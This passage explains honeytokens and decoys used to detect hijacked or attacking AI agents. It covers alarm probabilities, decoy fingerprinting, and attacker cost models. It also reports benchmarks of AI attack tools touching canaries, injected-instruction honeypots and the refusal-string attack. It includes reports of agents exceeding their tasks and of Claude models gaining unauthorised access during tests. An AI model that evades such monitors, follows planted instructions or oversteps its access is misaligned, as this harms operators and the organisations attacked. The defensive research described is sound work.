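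Hiding every detail may not help, because an unusually empty environment can also make an agent suspect a test. Honeytokens in a company's working systems have an advantage because the agent is doing a real job among real files, and only the token is fake. Even so, an agent that has learned to suspect conveniently placed passwords might avoid the fake ones. If it avoided the real ones too, the honeytokens would have helped contain it without raising an alarm. The operator would also get no alarm if the agent could tell them apart and used only the real ones.

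## Can attackers recognise and avoid the decoys?

Suppose Dana's files contain four real logins and four fake ones, and a thief who has copied all eight can't tell them apart. The first login the thief tries has a 50% chance of being fake. Chauhan and Revankar give the general formula. With $m$ real credentials, $k$ fake ones and a probability $\beta$ that the detector misses a fake one, a single random choice raises an alarm with probability

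$$\frac{k}{m+k}\,(1-\beta)$$

Their own detector caught 99% of single leaked honeytokens in a small test, which would make the figure 49.5% here.

A thief who tries several logins is much easier to catch. If the alarm always works, the chance that at least one of $n$ different choices is fake is

$$1-\frac{\binom{m}{n}}{\binom{m+k}{n}}$$

If a thief tries two of the eight logins, the chance that both are real is 4/8 × 3/7, or about 21%, so the chance of an alarm is about 79%. A thief who tries five is certain to hit a fake, because only four are real.

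All of this assumes that the thief chooses at random. Suppose one of Dana's notes says "payroll site: use the login ending in 83". A thief who wants the payroll records will use that login and no other, so the chance of an alarm is zero whether there are four fakes or four hundred. Weaker cues also help the thief. If the thief is $w$ times as likely to pick any given real login as any given fake one, the fraction in the first formula becomes

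$$\frac{k}{k+wm}$$

With four of each and $w=9$, the chance of an alarm on the first try falls from 50% to 10%.

Chauhan and Revankar call a cue like Dana's note a deployment error and leave it outside their model. The error is easy to make because an agent that logs in to services by itself needs a way to match each login to its service. In their prototype, the software that runs the tools keeps a labelled list of the real credentials, and nothing in the model's context indicates which of the visible credentials are real. An operator could also keep the real credentials out of the agent's files and context, so that $m$ is zero and every login a hijacked agent can find is a decoy.

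### What gives a decoy away

With honeywords, a thief should have only a 5% chance of picking the real password from a list of 20. Wang and colleagues tested this in *A Security Analysis of Honeywords* (2018), using more than 100 million real passwords. A thief who knew which passwords people commonly choose could pick the real one on the first guess about 29% to 33% of the time. With personal information about the account's owner, the rate rose to between 57% and 68%.

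Attackers can spot decoy passwords mainly because people choose passwords that mean something to them. If Dana's password ends in a birth year, a decoy with four other digits looks wrong to anyone who knows the year. With a 68% chance of picking the real password, a thief who targets only Dana's account is about twice as likely to get in unnoticed as to set off the alarm. A thief who tries ten accounts will still almost certainly set it off.

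Other decoys stand out because of how they raise the alarm. Msaad, Srinivasa and colleagues (2023), in *Honeysweeper*, examined Canarytokens, an open-source service that produces 20 types of honeytoken, including documents, web addresses and access keys. They could recognise 14 of the 20 types without setting off an alarm, which is called fingerprinting. They found several kinds of cue:

- Some files contained an address that belonged to the honeytoken service.
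- The service made its documents from templates that never changed, so copies shared the same metadata and a constant file size.
- Its identifiers had a fixed length.
- The code for fake programs used the same built-in details to create each program's certificate.

The 14 are types of honeytoken, so this doesn't mean that attackers can recognise 70% of the honeytokens in use. The service could also remove many of the cues by varying what it generates. The address is harder to remove, because a document that sends an alert when it is opened has to contain the address to send it to. A fake login doesn't need to contain an address, since the server where somebody tries it can raise the alarm.

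A decoy with perfect contents can still look out of place. Tracebit, a company that sells canaries, warns that some older ones don't match the systems around them, or show that nobody has opened them for six months. A person might not bother to check hundreds of files for such signs, but a language model can do it quickly. Tracebit also built a simulated company on AWS to test AI attackers, and writes in *Inside the Tracebit Deception Factory* that some agents noticed the AWS environment was fake.

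### More convincing decoys

Chauhan and Revankar try to remove the cues from the credential itself. Their generator counts how often each character follows another in real credentials of one type, then produces new strings with similar patterns. It adds random noise to the counts to limit how much any one real credential can influence the generator, which helps protect the real credentials from anyone who studies it. Chauhan and Revankar point out that the noise doesn't guarantee that the fakes look real.

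One paper lists five tests for telling generated credentials from real ones, including checks on format and randomness and a small neural network. However, its published results only cover how well its detector finds the planted tokens in a small set of scenarios. Unlike an attacker, the detector starts with information on which tokens are fake. To estimate how often an attacker would choose a fake, we would need to know how often the neural network, or preferably a capable language model, could pick out the real credential.

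*PHANTOM* (Weinberg, 2026) concentrates on the text around the credential. The program takes a description of an organisation, including its domain, services, databases and teams, and uses those names throughout the fake file. For example, a fake key for a payments company comes with a username that mentions the payments service, instead of a generic one like `admin`.

Weinberg compared 32 of these honeytokens with 32 made from fixed templates, covering eight types of credential and four invented organisations. The average "believability score", on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.778 for PHANTOM and 0.576 for the templates. "Human acceptance" was 100% for PHANTOM and 6.2% for the templates, but no humans judged the files. The software calculated this figure with a formula that gave more than half the weight to how well a file fitted its organisation.

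The three scanners that looked for fakes were also simulations, and one of them checked for the organisation's own terms. PHANTOM puts those terms in its decoys, so it was almost bound to do well. The results show that the program works as Weinberg designed it to, but not whether it would fool an attacker. Weinberg suggests a larger study with human security professionals, which would be much better evidence.

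The scoring also missed that the fake AWS key identifiers were one character too long. The generator and the format check both used 17 characters after the four-letter prefix, but real identifiers of this kind have 16, so anyone who counted could recognise the fakes. A more basic limitation is that AWS never issued the invented keys, so trying one wouldn't alert the defender. A live alarm requires a genuine key to a monitored account, although PHANTOM could still write a convincing file around it.

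### Attackers who check first

An attacker who can't recognise a fake key at a glance may be able to identify it with more effort, such as extra time or computation. A simple model shows how this changes what an alarm means. The operator mixes fake keys with real ones, and a share $q$ of the keys are fake. An attacker finds one key and can leave it alone, use it straight away, or run a perfectly reliable check and use it only if it is real. The attacker gains $V$ from using a real key, loses $L$ from using a fake one, and loses $c$ by checking.

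| Choice | Attacker's expected gain |
|---|---|
| Leave the key | $0$ |
| Use it unchecked | $(1-q)V-qL$ |
| Check it first | $(1-q)V-c$ |

Checking is better than using the key blindly if $c<qL$, and better than leaving it if $c<(1-q)V$. Suppose half the keys are fake, a real key is worth 10, and 100 attackers find one key each:

| Loss from using a fake key | Cost of checking | Attackers' best choice | Alarms | Real keys used |
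|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Can't check | Use the key | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 1 | Check first | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | Can't check | Leave it | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | Check first | 0 | 50 |
| 20 | 6 | Leave it | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, an easy check for decoys removes all the alarms but protects no real keys. An operator who saw the alarms stop might wrongly conclude that the attacks had stopped. In the next two rows, attackers leave every real key alone for fear of being caught, until they find an easy way to check for decoys, and the operator sees no alarms before or after that. So an operator can't tell from the number of alarms whether attackers are deterred or are avoiding the decoys.

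The third row matches an argument that the economist Joshua Gans made in a newsletter post in August 2026. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) quotes his view that honeytokens may be more useful than they look because "their possible existence will make AI agents more cautious". That requires agents that try to avoid being caught and have no easy, low-risk way to check whether a token is a decoy. An operator can make checking riskier by choosing decoys that raise the alarm when somebody checks them. At Grafana Labs, for example, the intruder alerted the security team by trying to find out who owned a key.

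*Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) studies a similar game with whole computers instead of keys. The defender can disguise real computers as honeypots and vice versa, and the attacker decides whether to attack or withdraw. An attacker who can't detect the disguise ignores what a computer looks like and decides based on the share of honeypots in the network. In one example, raising that share from 40% to 41% makes the attacker withdraw.

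Pawlick and Zhu then give the attacker a detector that sometimes notices deception, and are surprised to find that this can leave the defender better off. *Honey-X* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2021) explains why. An attacker with a poor detector may ignore it and attack recklessly, while one with a good detector heeds its warnings and attacks less often. The operator therefore gains some protection if an attacker's check sometimes makes them avoid real targets. The table above doesn't show this benefit because it assumes a perfect check, so the attacker never gives up a real key.

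### AI-driven intruders and obvious bait

Reworr and Volkov were among the first to look for AI intruders outside the laboratory. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024) describes their honeypot on the open internet, which hid instructions in its replies and measured how quickly visitors responded. A language model might follow the instructions, but an ordinary attack program wouldn't, and a human would respond more slowly. In about three months they recorded more than eight million attack attempts, of which only eight appeared to come from AI agents. Attackers use agents far more now, so the count is a poor guide to current attacks. The method has probably also become less reliable, because developers increasingly train models to resist injected instructions, as *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes.

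Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, used decoys to detect and stop attacking agents. They protected all 11 deliberately vulnerable practice machines in their test. Their 15 techniques included planting honeytokens, hiding real assets and trapping agents in loops, and most didn't rely on prompt injection. The 100% success rate is for protecting machines, not for detecting attackers with honeytokens.

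*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a summary of research by the security company Horizon3.ai, suggests that capable models do not reliably avoid decoys that look too good to be true, such as a file called `passwords.txt`. The researchers showed 174 extracts from file listings, web traffic and similar material to 21 models, and asked them which lines they would attack and which looked like traps. The models chose to attack 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for 47 human red-teamers in an earlier study.

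When a model's reasoning mentioned that something might be a trap, the model still attacked it 73% of the time and avoided it only 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned traps in 98% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick in 10%, but the two models fell for traps at similar rates, 73% and 68%.

These results may not show how models would behave in a real intrusion. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single step, with no tools or memory. Choosing a trap on a questionnaire has no consequences, so a model has little reason to avoid any target. In a real intrusion, touching a trap could end the attack.

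### ARTEX and the canaries

Tracebit's tests are closer to a real intrusion, because the agents have tools and can take over a simulated company. In its first benchmark, Tracebit (2026) ran ten models 951 times. In 95.9% of cases, canaries raised an alarm before the attack succeeded, with a median warning of eight minutes before the first critical action.

In November 2026 the company tested ARTEX, the attack tool that one of the thieves in the Dragos investigation had used. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* gives results for AntiFox, a modified version, running six different models. The agents started with limited access to an AWS account and tried to reach protected data or gain more privileges. They touched a canary in all 59 runs:

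| Model running ARTEX | Runs | Median time to first canary touch | Runs that reached an objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 10 | 1 min 31 s | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 10 | 1 min 46 s | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9 | 2 min 43 s | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 | 3 min 54 s | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 10 | 4 min 6 s | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 12 min 36 s | 0 |

The agents touched a canary in all 59 runs. If the true chance of touching one were 95%, that would happen only about 5% of the time, so the true rate for these agents in this environment is probably above 95%. It could be different in another company's systems, because all the runs took place in Tracebit's own test environment, where its staff had placed the canaries. Tracebit also sells canaries, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

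The environment also contained nine other traps, which Tracebit calls Context Bombs, meant to waste an agent's time or steer it away from real targets. The agents reached an objective in 58 of 60 runs with neither canaries nor these traps, and in 11 of 59 runs with both. Tracebit doesn't give results for ARTEX with canaries alone, so we can't tell how much of the protection came from the canaries. The other traps may also have kept some agents busy for longer, giving them more chances to touch a canary.

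The attack software seems to matter as much as the model. In an earlier test, reported in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), Astra reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with nine Context Bombs in place, and GLM did so in 2 of 10. With ARTEX, Astra reached an objective in none of 10 runs and GLM in 5 of 9. These samples are small, but Astra's results differ too much to be explained by chance alone. A decoy that stops a model in one attack tool may not stop it in another.

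### Attackers who know the signs

Most of these agents had no special knowledge of decoys. Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, tested how much such knowledge helps models recognise honeypots. They gave three models the same tools and networks, but added an explanation of known honeypot cues to some of the prompts. With the explanation, the models correctly identified 97% of the honeypots, up from 19% without it, and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7% on the real service.

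The cues appeared about equally often in both groups, so the models without the explanation had usually seen the evidence but hadn't interpreted it as a sign of deception. This is bad news for defenders, because an attacker can easily add a few paragraphs of explanation to a prompt. However, the test covered well-known open-source honeypots whose weaknesses researchers had already published, and a new or customised decoy would be harder to recognise. Knowing about the decoys seemed to help attackers less in AgentShield's adaptive test, where 7 of 84 successful attacks escaped detection, but few of those attacks used that knowledge sensibly.

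A recognised honeypot can also become a target. Cordeiro and colleagues found a way to disable one type without leaving an entry in its log, and a way to make a second type report false information. They told the developers before publishing. Such flaws are another reason to keep alarms and their records where an intruder can't reach them.

Suspicion also has drawbacks for the attacker. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) describes RedHerring, a system that plants fake flaws in a program's code to waste the time of AI models looking for real ones. When the researchers warned a model that the code might contain decoys, it still spent about 30% of its output on them. It also confirmed 37% fewer real flaws than it did with the same warning in code without decoys. Even without decoys, the warning led the model to find fewer flaws, presumably because it dismissed some real ones.

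Tracebit exploited this kind of suspicion by planting a fake security report that labelled real, vulnerable resources as canaries. Four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report and in 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early. But an attacker who had heard of the trick could use the report as a list of targets, so this defence could do real harm once it became well known. Tracebit expects its research to enter models' training data soon, and says that more capable models are already harder to deceive.

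The evidence on warning agents about decoys is mixed. hrbrmstr reports that telling agents there might be decoys sharply reduced their success in another of Tracebit's tests. Horizon3.ai, however, found that models attack traps they have recognised. The prompts, the types of decoy or the lack of consequences in Horizon3.ai's questionnaire may explain the difference. Warnings may also make agents less likely to touch a canary, so an operator who announces the decoys could get better protection and fewer alarms.

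### Would a quieter agent touch a canary?

ARTEX is easy to catch partly because it searches so widely. Tracebit cites Google's finding that tools of this kind give up stealth for speed. In one real intrusion, an agent using ARTEX produced 240 log entries while trying to run commands on a server. In another, it listed more than 110,000 entries from a company's directory of users and computers.

A screenshot from Tracebit's tests shows that ARTEX had tested 248 of 349 assets. Suppose three of those assets were decoys and the agent chose what to test at random. By the formula for several choices, an agent that tested 248 assets would have about a 98% chance of touching at least one decoy, compared with a 4% chance for an agent that tested five. Real agents don't choose at random, and a well-placed decoy should be touched more often than this, but an agent with good information about where to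 look will often need very few tests.

*Optional Traps* describes such an agent, though nobody had told it to be stealthy. The agent, a small model, attacked a service that stored private records. The researchers had planted decoys, including a fake backup file, but had also left a real access key on a page meant for developers. The model found the real key and copied the records in six requests, without touching a decoy. It did the same with a second set of decoys. These were only two runs, but they show why a decoy may never raise an alarm if an attacker can reach a real secret without touching it.

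The researchers then put a canary on the route itself. They removed the real key and ran another small model 20 times under each of three conditions:

| What the model found on the developers' page | Runs in which it copied the records | Runs in which it used the canary |
|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 of 20 | No canary present |
| Nothing; the page was gone | 0 of 20 | No canary present |
| A canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

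Removing the real key stopped the theft with or without a canary. The canary let the software detect the attack and cut off the attacker's access in the 19 runs where the model used the fake key. In the remaining run, the model read the page but tried a different, invalid credential. The instructions told the model which pages to visit, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would find the canary by itself. The model also had only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have been more likely to recognise a key in such a convenient place as a decoy.

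A stealthier agent would probably touch fewer canaries than ARTEX did, especially if it had a prompt like the one in *Rouxii* and an easy way to check keys. Tracebit hasn't described a test that rewards agents for staying unnoticed, so nobody knows how large the difference would be. Defenders may be able to respond by changing the decoys during an attack. *Say Shibboleth* describes a system called AgentSnare that adds fake files and services based on what the agent has done so far. It could put a decoy in front of an agent that searches very little, but only if something else has already revealed the attack.

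## How often do decoys raise false alarms?

Backup programs, new employees and agents can raise false alarms by touching a decoy during legitimate work. Sellers of decoys sometimes promise that this won't happen. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to Honeytokens* argues that a system that monitors honeytokens "will not have any false positives" because only unauthorised users are meant to touch them, but that intention doesn't prevent authorised users from doing so.

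The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is more careful in a guide to decoys that it published on 16 September 2026. In its definition of honeytokens, CISA says that any interaction "strongly suggests" unauthorised activity (quoted in Starks, 2026, *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers*). According to Tracebit's *CISA's new decoy guidance*, the guide recommends putting decoys where legitimate users rarely or never interact with them. If an agent runs a million times, even rare interactions could cause many false alarms.

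### What zero alarms in 485 runs establishes

AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs. A system with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% would also do this about 62% of the time, so the result is compatible with a range of rates. Rassul and Rashid calculate the top of that range with the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions. When there are no alarms in $n$ runs, the upper limit is

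$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 485 runs, this gives 3.84/488.84, or about 0.79%. If Dana's assistant handled 200 requests a day, a rate of 0.79% would mean three false alarms every two days.

The calculation treats the 485 runs as independent, but Rassul and Rashid ran 97 tasks five times each. Repeating a task can't reveal problems with kinds of requests that aren't among the 97. If each task counted only once, the upper limit would be 3.8%. The *AgentShield* test also covered only one model, and the fake credentials had almost no opportunity to cause a false alarm because the agents never opened the files that contained them.

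Chauhan and Revankar's search for planted credentials had a false-alarm rate of 0.00 on 1,000 harmless prompts. Even if 0.00 means there were no false alarms, the upper confidence limit on the true rate is 0.38%. A search for the real secrets had a false-alarm rate of 8%, perhaps because real credentials have legitimate uses. This supports the main argument for decoys, that they cause far fewer false alarms than monitoring real secrets.

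Showing that a false-alarm rate is very low takes many test runs. By the same formula, an operator needs about 3,800 harmless runs without an alarm to get the upper limit down to 0.1%, and about 384,000 to get it down to 0.001%.

### When attacks are rare

Precision, the share of alarms that real attacks cause, depends on how common attacks are. If a share $\pi$ of runs are hijackings, the decoys detect a share $d$ of them, and a share $f$ of harmless runs raise an alarm, precision is

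$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Suppose an operator's agents complete a million runs, 100 of them are hijackings, and decoys detect 90% of the hijackings:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79% | about 7,900 | 90 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 90 | 90% |

AgentShield's result is consistent with every row of this table. An operator who read "zero false alarms" and expected every alarm to be real could find that 99 out of 100 were false.

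In 2026, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for very rare events after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. The first stage's precision of about one in 2.3 million is weak evidence about honeytokens, because that stage was deliberately broad and didn't use decoys. But the case shows how a second check can make a large number of weak alarms manageable.

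A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, so contact with a second decoy may add very little. For example, if Dana's assistant reads a whole folder containing ten decoys, it sets off ten alarms for the same innocent reason. An attempt to send one of the fake passwords to an outside address would be much stronger evidence.

### Innocent causes

Agents often read more than they need. *Honeypots for AI Agents* explains that an agent on a programmer's computer usually has all the programmer's permissions. It may open password files while gathering background information, or decide that a password it finds is relevant to its task.

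Decoys that work well for people can be badly suited to agents. *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) lists examples from CISA's guide, including a fake spreadsheet called `Project_Metrics.xlsx` on a monitored shared drive. If Dana asked for last quarter's project figures, the assistant might well search the drive and open that file. Dana would then get a report containing invented figures, and the security team would get a false alarm. A fake administrator password would be safer, because few office tasks require one.

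An agent that hasn't been hijacked can still set off an alarm by exceeding its task, as happened in most of the Siren escapes. *Honeypots for AI Agents* suggests using these alarms to decide where to narrow an agent's permissions.

Ordinary software can set off decoys even when no agent is involved. Backup programs and virus scanners read every file they can reach, so they will trigger any decoy that raises an alarm when read. A fake key that raises an alarm only when used avoids this, unless the company runs a program like TruffleHog, which set off Grafana Labs' alarm by testing a stolen key. The operator can exempt known programs, but an intruder who takes over the backup account would then be exempt too. It is better to exempt only the program's normal activity, such as reading files at night from one server.

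Staff can also set off decoys by accident. On a computer that several programmers share, one of them may find a planted password and try it for a real task. Giving agents their own machines prevents this.

Some decoys also try to stop the attacker's model, which makes mistakes more harmful. Canary, a commercial decoy service, offers documents containing text that triggers the model's safety rules so that it stops working. Its makers warn customers that testing this text with their own account could get the account suspended. A company's own agent could presumably cause the same problem by opening the document during ordinary work.

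Models sometimes repeat a prompt canary without leaking anything else, as probably happened with the modified version of Rebuff. A marker can also spread through saved conversations and error reports. If Dana's operator asked an agent to summarise yesterday's alarms, the summary could contain the marker and set off another alarm.

Finally, a token may match by accident because it is too short or too ordinary. An operator who used the word "cedar" as a prompt canary would get an alarm whenever somebody discussed garden furniture. *Canary Tokens for LLMs* warns that even random strings can cause trouble in fields such as cryptography, where harmless text also contains random-looking strings. If a token has $k$ characters from an alphabet of $A$, the expected number of accidental matches in $L$ characters of random text from the same alphabet is about

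$$\frac{L}{A^k}$$

In a trillion random characters, a canary of eight hexadecimal digits, Rebuff's default length, would match by chance about 233 times on average. With eight characters chosen from digits and both cases of letters, the average is 0.005. Adding a few characters almost eliminates chance matches, and with 16 hexadecimal digits the average is about 0.00000005. Most text isn't random, so these figures are too high for ordinary email, but a company that scans encoded attachments could see rates closer to them.

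The false-alarm rates for AgentShield, Rebuff, and Chauhan and Revankar's detector come from prepared test messages, which are unlikely to capture false alarms caused by backup programs or curious colleagues. Ben Salem's study of students' own computers is closer to everyday use, though it studied people rather than agents. If 1,000 employees set off decoys at the same rate as the students who had ten decoys each, they would cause about 150 false alarms a week. An operator can measure the rate for agents by running the decoys in shadow mode and investigating each alarm.

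### Alarms that somebody causes on purpose

An attacker can cause false alarms deliberately, to stop an agent from working or to hide a real attack. *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, describes a simple case. Anthropic publishes a test string that makes Claude stop immediately. Somebody posted the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, and the agent's session ended every time its software fetched that page. The blog post is the only source for this incident, but the attack it describes required only a Wikipedia account.

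Anthropic's honeytokens create a similar risk because the inference hook blocks any request that contains one. Suppose a stranger learns the token from Dana's payroll folder and puts it in an email. Whenever Dana asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant reads the email and the hook blocks the next request, even if the stranger hasn't persuaded the model to do anything.

Two things limit the damage. Pogorelec reports that each organisation's tokens affect only its own traffic, so an attacker can't use one stolen token against every customer. The organisation can also replace an exposed token to restore service. It should plant the new token before it stops checking for the old one, so that the payroll folder is never left unprotected. The attacker's email therefore keeps working until the change is complete.

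If each location had a different token, the operator would need to replace only the one that leaked and would know which location it came from. The software could also record which tool result contained the token, so the operator could tell an email from a payroll file. It shouldn't ignore tokens in email, though, because somebody could have forwarded the real payroll folder.

An attacker can also hide a real alarm by deliberately setting off many false ones. In the last row of the precision table, 90 of 100 alarms come from hijackings. If an attacker adds 1,000 false alarms, that share falls to about 8%, and the security team may no longer investigate every alarm.

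Honeywords, the false passwords that a website stores next to the real one, can also raise false alarms. They have to look plausible to a thief who has stolen the password file, but plausible passwords are often easy for an outsider to guess. Suppose Dana's password ends in two digits and the site makes its 19 false passwords by changing only those digits. Somebody who knows the rest of the password but guesses the wrong ending has a 19 in 99 chance, about 19%, of setting off the alarm. Dana could also set it off by forgetting the digits. If the site responds by resetting every customer's password, one wrong guess could cause a lot of disruption.

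In *Bernoulli Honeywords* (2024), Ke Coby Wang and Michael Reiter propose choosing false passwords in a way that makes this risk possible to calculate. Every possible password except the real one becomes a false password with the same small probability $p$, independently of the others. Knowing Dana's habits then doesn't help an outsider guess which passwords are false. The chance that $n$ different wrong guesses set off at least one alarm is

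$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, 1,000 wrong guesses have about a 1% chance of causing a false alarm. A thief with the password file who tests a list of ten million likely passwords would find about 100 false ones for each account. The real password may still stand out if it is much more popular than the rest.

A large site receives far more than 1,000 wrong guesses. Ten million guesses spread across its accounts would produce about 100 false alarms. The site could choose a smaller $p$ or wait for several alarms before it concludes that somebody has stolen the file, but either change could make it slower to detect a real theft.

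### Setting a threshold from harmless traffic

A search for an exact string has no threshold to adjust. Detectors that look for altered or partial tokens usually produce a score, and the operator has to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Chauhan and Revankar use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from examples of harmless traffic:

1. The operator chooses the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, $\alpha$.
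2. The detector scores $n$ harmless examples that played no part in its training.
3. The software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.
4. Any new text with a higher score raises an alarm.

With 999 examples and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. If new harmless text resembles the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions in the combined list. The score triggers an alarm only if it lands in the top ten positions, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

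This works whatever the distribution of the scores, but it requires exchangeability, which means that the new harmless text and the old examples were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in Dana's work could break this assumption. If the company began handling contracts full of long reference numbers, harmless text might score higher and cause many more alarms. An attacker could also send harmless text designed to score highly. The operator therefore has to keep checking the actual false alarm rate and recalibrate when the work or the model changes.

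The limit is also only an average. If 90% of an assistant's work never causes false alarms and the other 10% causes them one time in ten, the overall rate is still 1%. Somebody who uses the assistant only for the second kind of work would find it very unreliable.

In Chauhan and Revankar's small test, calibration raised the share of cases within the threshold from 98.4% to 99.8%, against a target of 99%. Precision was perfect with and without calibration, so the main benefit shown was not having to adjust the threshold by hand. Calibration can't make a weak detector precise. A 1% limit on false alarms would still allow about 10,000 in a million runs, and a 0.001% limit would require at least 99,999 harmless examples.

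### Choosing a response

CISA's guide recommends connecting each decoy to a clear response procedure, according to Zorz. The guide is voluntary and aimed mainly at small and medium-sized organisations (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure to Plant Decoys Inside Networks*). These organisations often have nobody to investigate alarms at night, so they benefit especially from deciding in advance what the software should do by itself.

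The right response depends on precision and on the cost of being wrong. Let $q$ be the precision of the alarm, $H$ the harm that a response would prevent in a real attack, and $C$ the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding is worthwhile on average if

$$qH>(1-q)C$$

$H$ has to be more than about 11 times $C$ with 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones, but only more than about a ninth of $C$ with ten false alarms and 90 real ones. A pause that takes ten minutes of Dana's time is worthwhile even at 8% precision if it prevents about two hours' worth of damage in a real attack. At the same precision, a response that shut down the company's invoicing for a day would have to prevent as much damage as about 11 days of shutdown would cause.

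| Response | If the attack is real | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | The attack continues until somebody reads the log | Somebody spends a few minutes on it |
| Pause for a person | The attack stops if the person makes the right decision | The user waits |
| Block the request | The attack stops at that point, though the agent may try again | The task fails, and an outsider may be able to cause this repeatedly |
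| Revoke real keys | Copied keys stop working | Every service that uses those keys may stop |

Logging suits newly planted decoys whose false-alarm rate is still unknown. It is a poor choice for an agent that can send email or money, because the harm may be done within seconds.

Pausing is a sensible compromise only if somebody pays attention to the alarm. Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each as the number grew. Most of those requests were probably harmless, and decoy alarms should be much rarer, but a reviewer who sees 11 false alarms for every real one could easily form the same habit. It would make more sense to send the alarm to a security team than to Dana, who wants the summary and may not know what the warning means.

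Automatic blocking makes sense when an agent's action is both dangerous and easy to retry later. If the assistant puts a fake password in an outgoing email, the software can hold that one message while the rest of the work continues. A false alarm then delays Dana's email. Blocking an agent just for reading a decoy makes sense only in places where the agent should never be.

The operator should try to find out who set off the alarm before doing anything more drastic. The security company Sysdig planted a file telling any language model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. Crystal Morin, a strategist at the company, told Mascellino that every AI-driven attacker they tracked repeated the marker, while a human attacker opened the file twice and ignored the instruction. Snare, a decoy system described in *Honeypots for AI Agents*, labels an alarm "Likely AI agent" if the request comes from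 a cloud service. Both clues can help identify an AI agent, but neither shows whose agent it is, because the operator's own assistant might also repeat the marker or run on a cloud service.

Revoking real keys is the most disruptive response, but waiting can be worse if an outsider may already have them. When somebody outside the company tries a planted key, the operator should immediately replace the real keys stored beside it. When the company's own agent has only read the planted key, the operator can first check whether anything left the system. An operator who has practised replacing keys without interrupting other services has a lower $C$, and can justify replacing them on weaker evidence.
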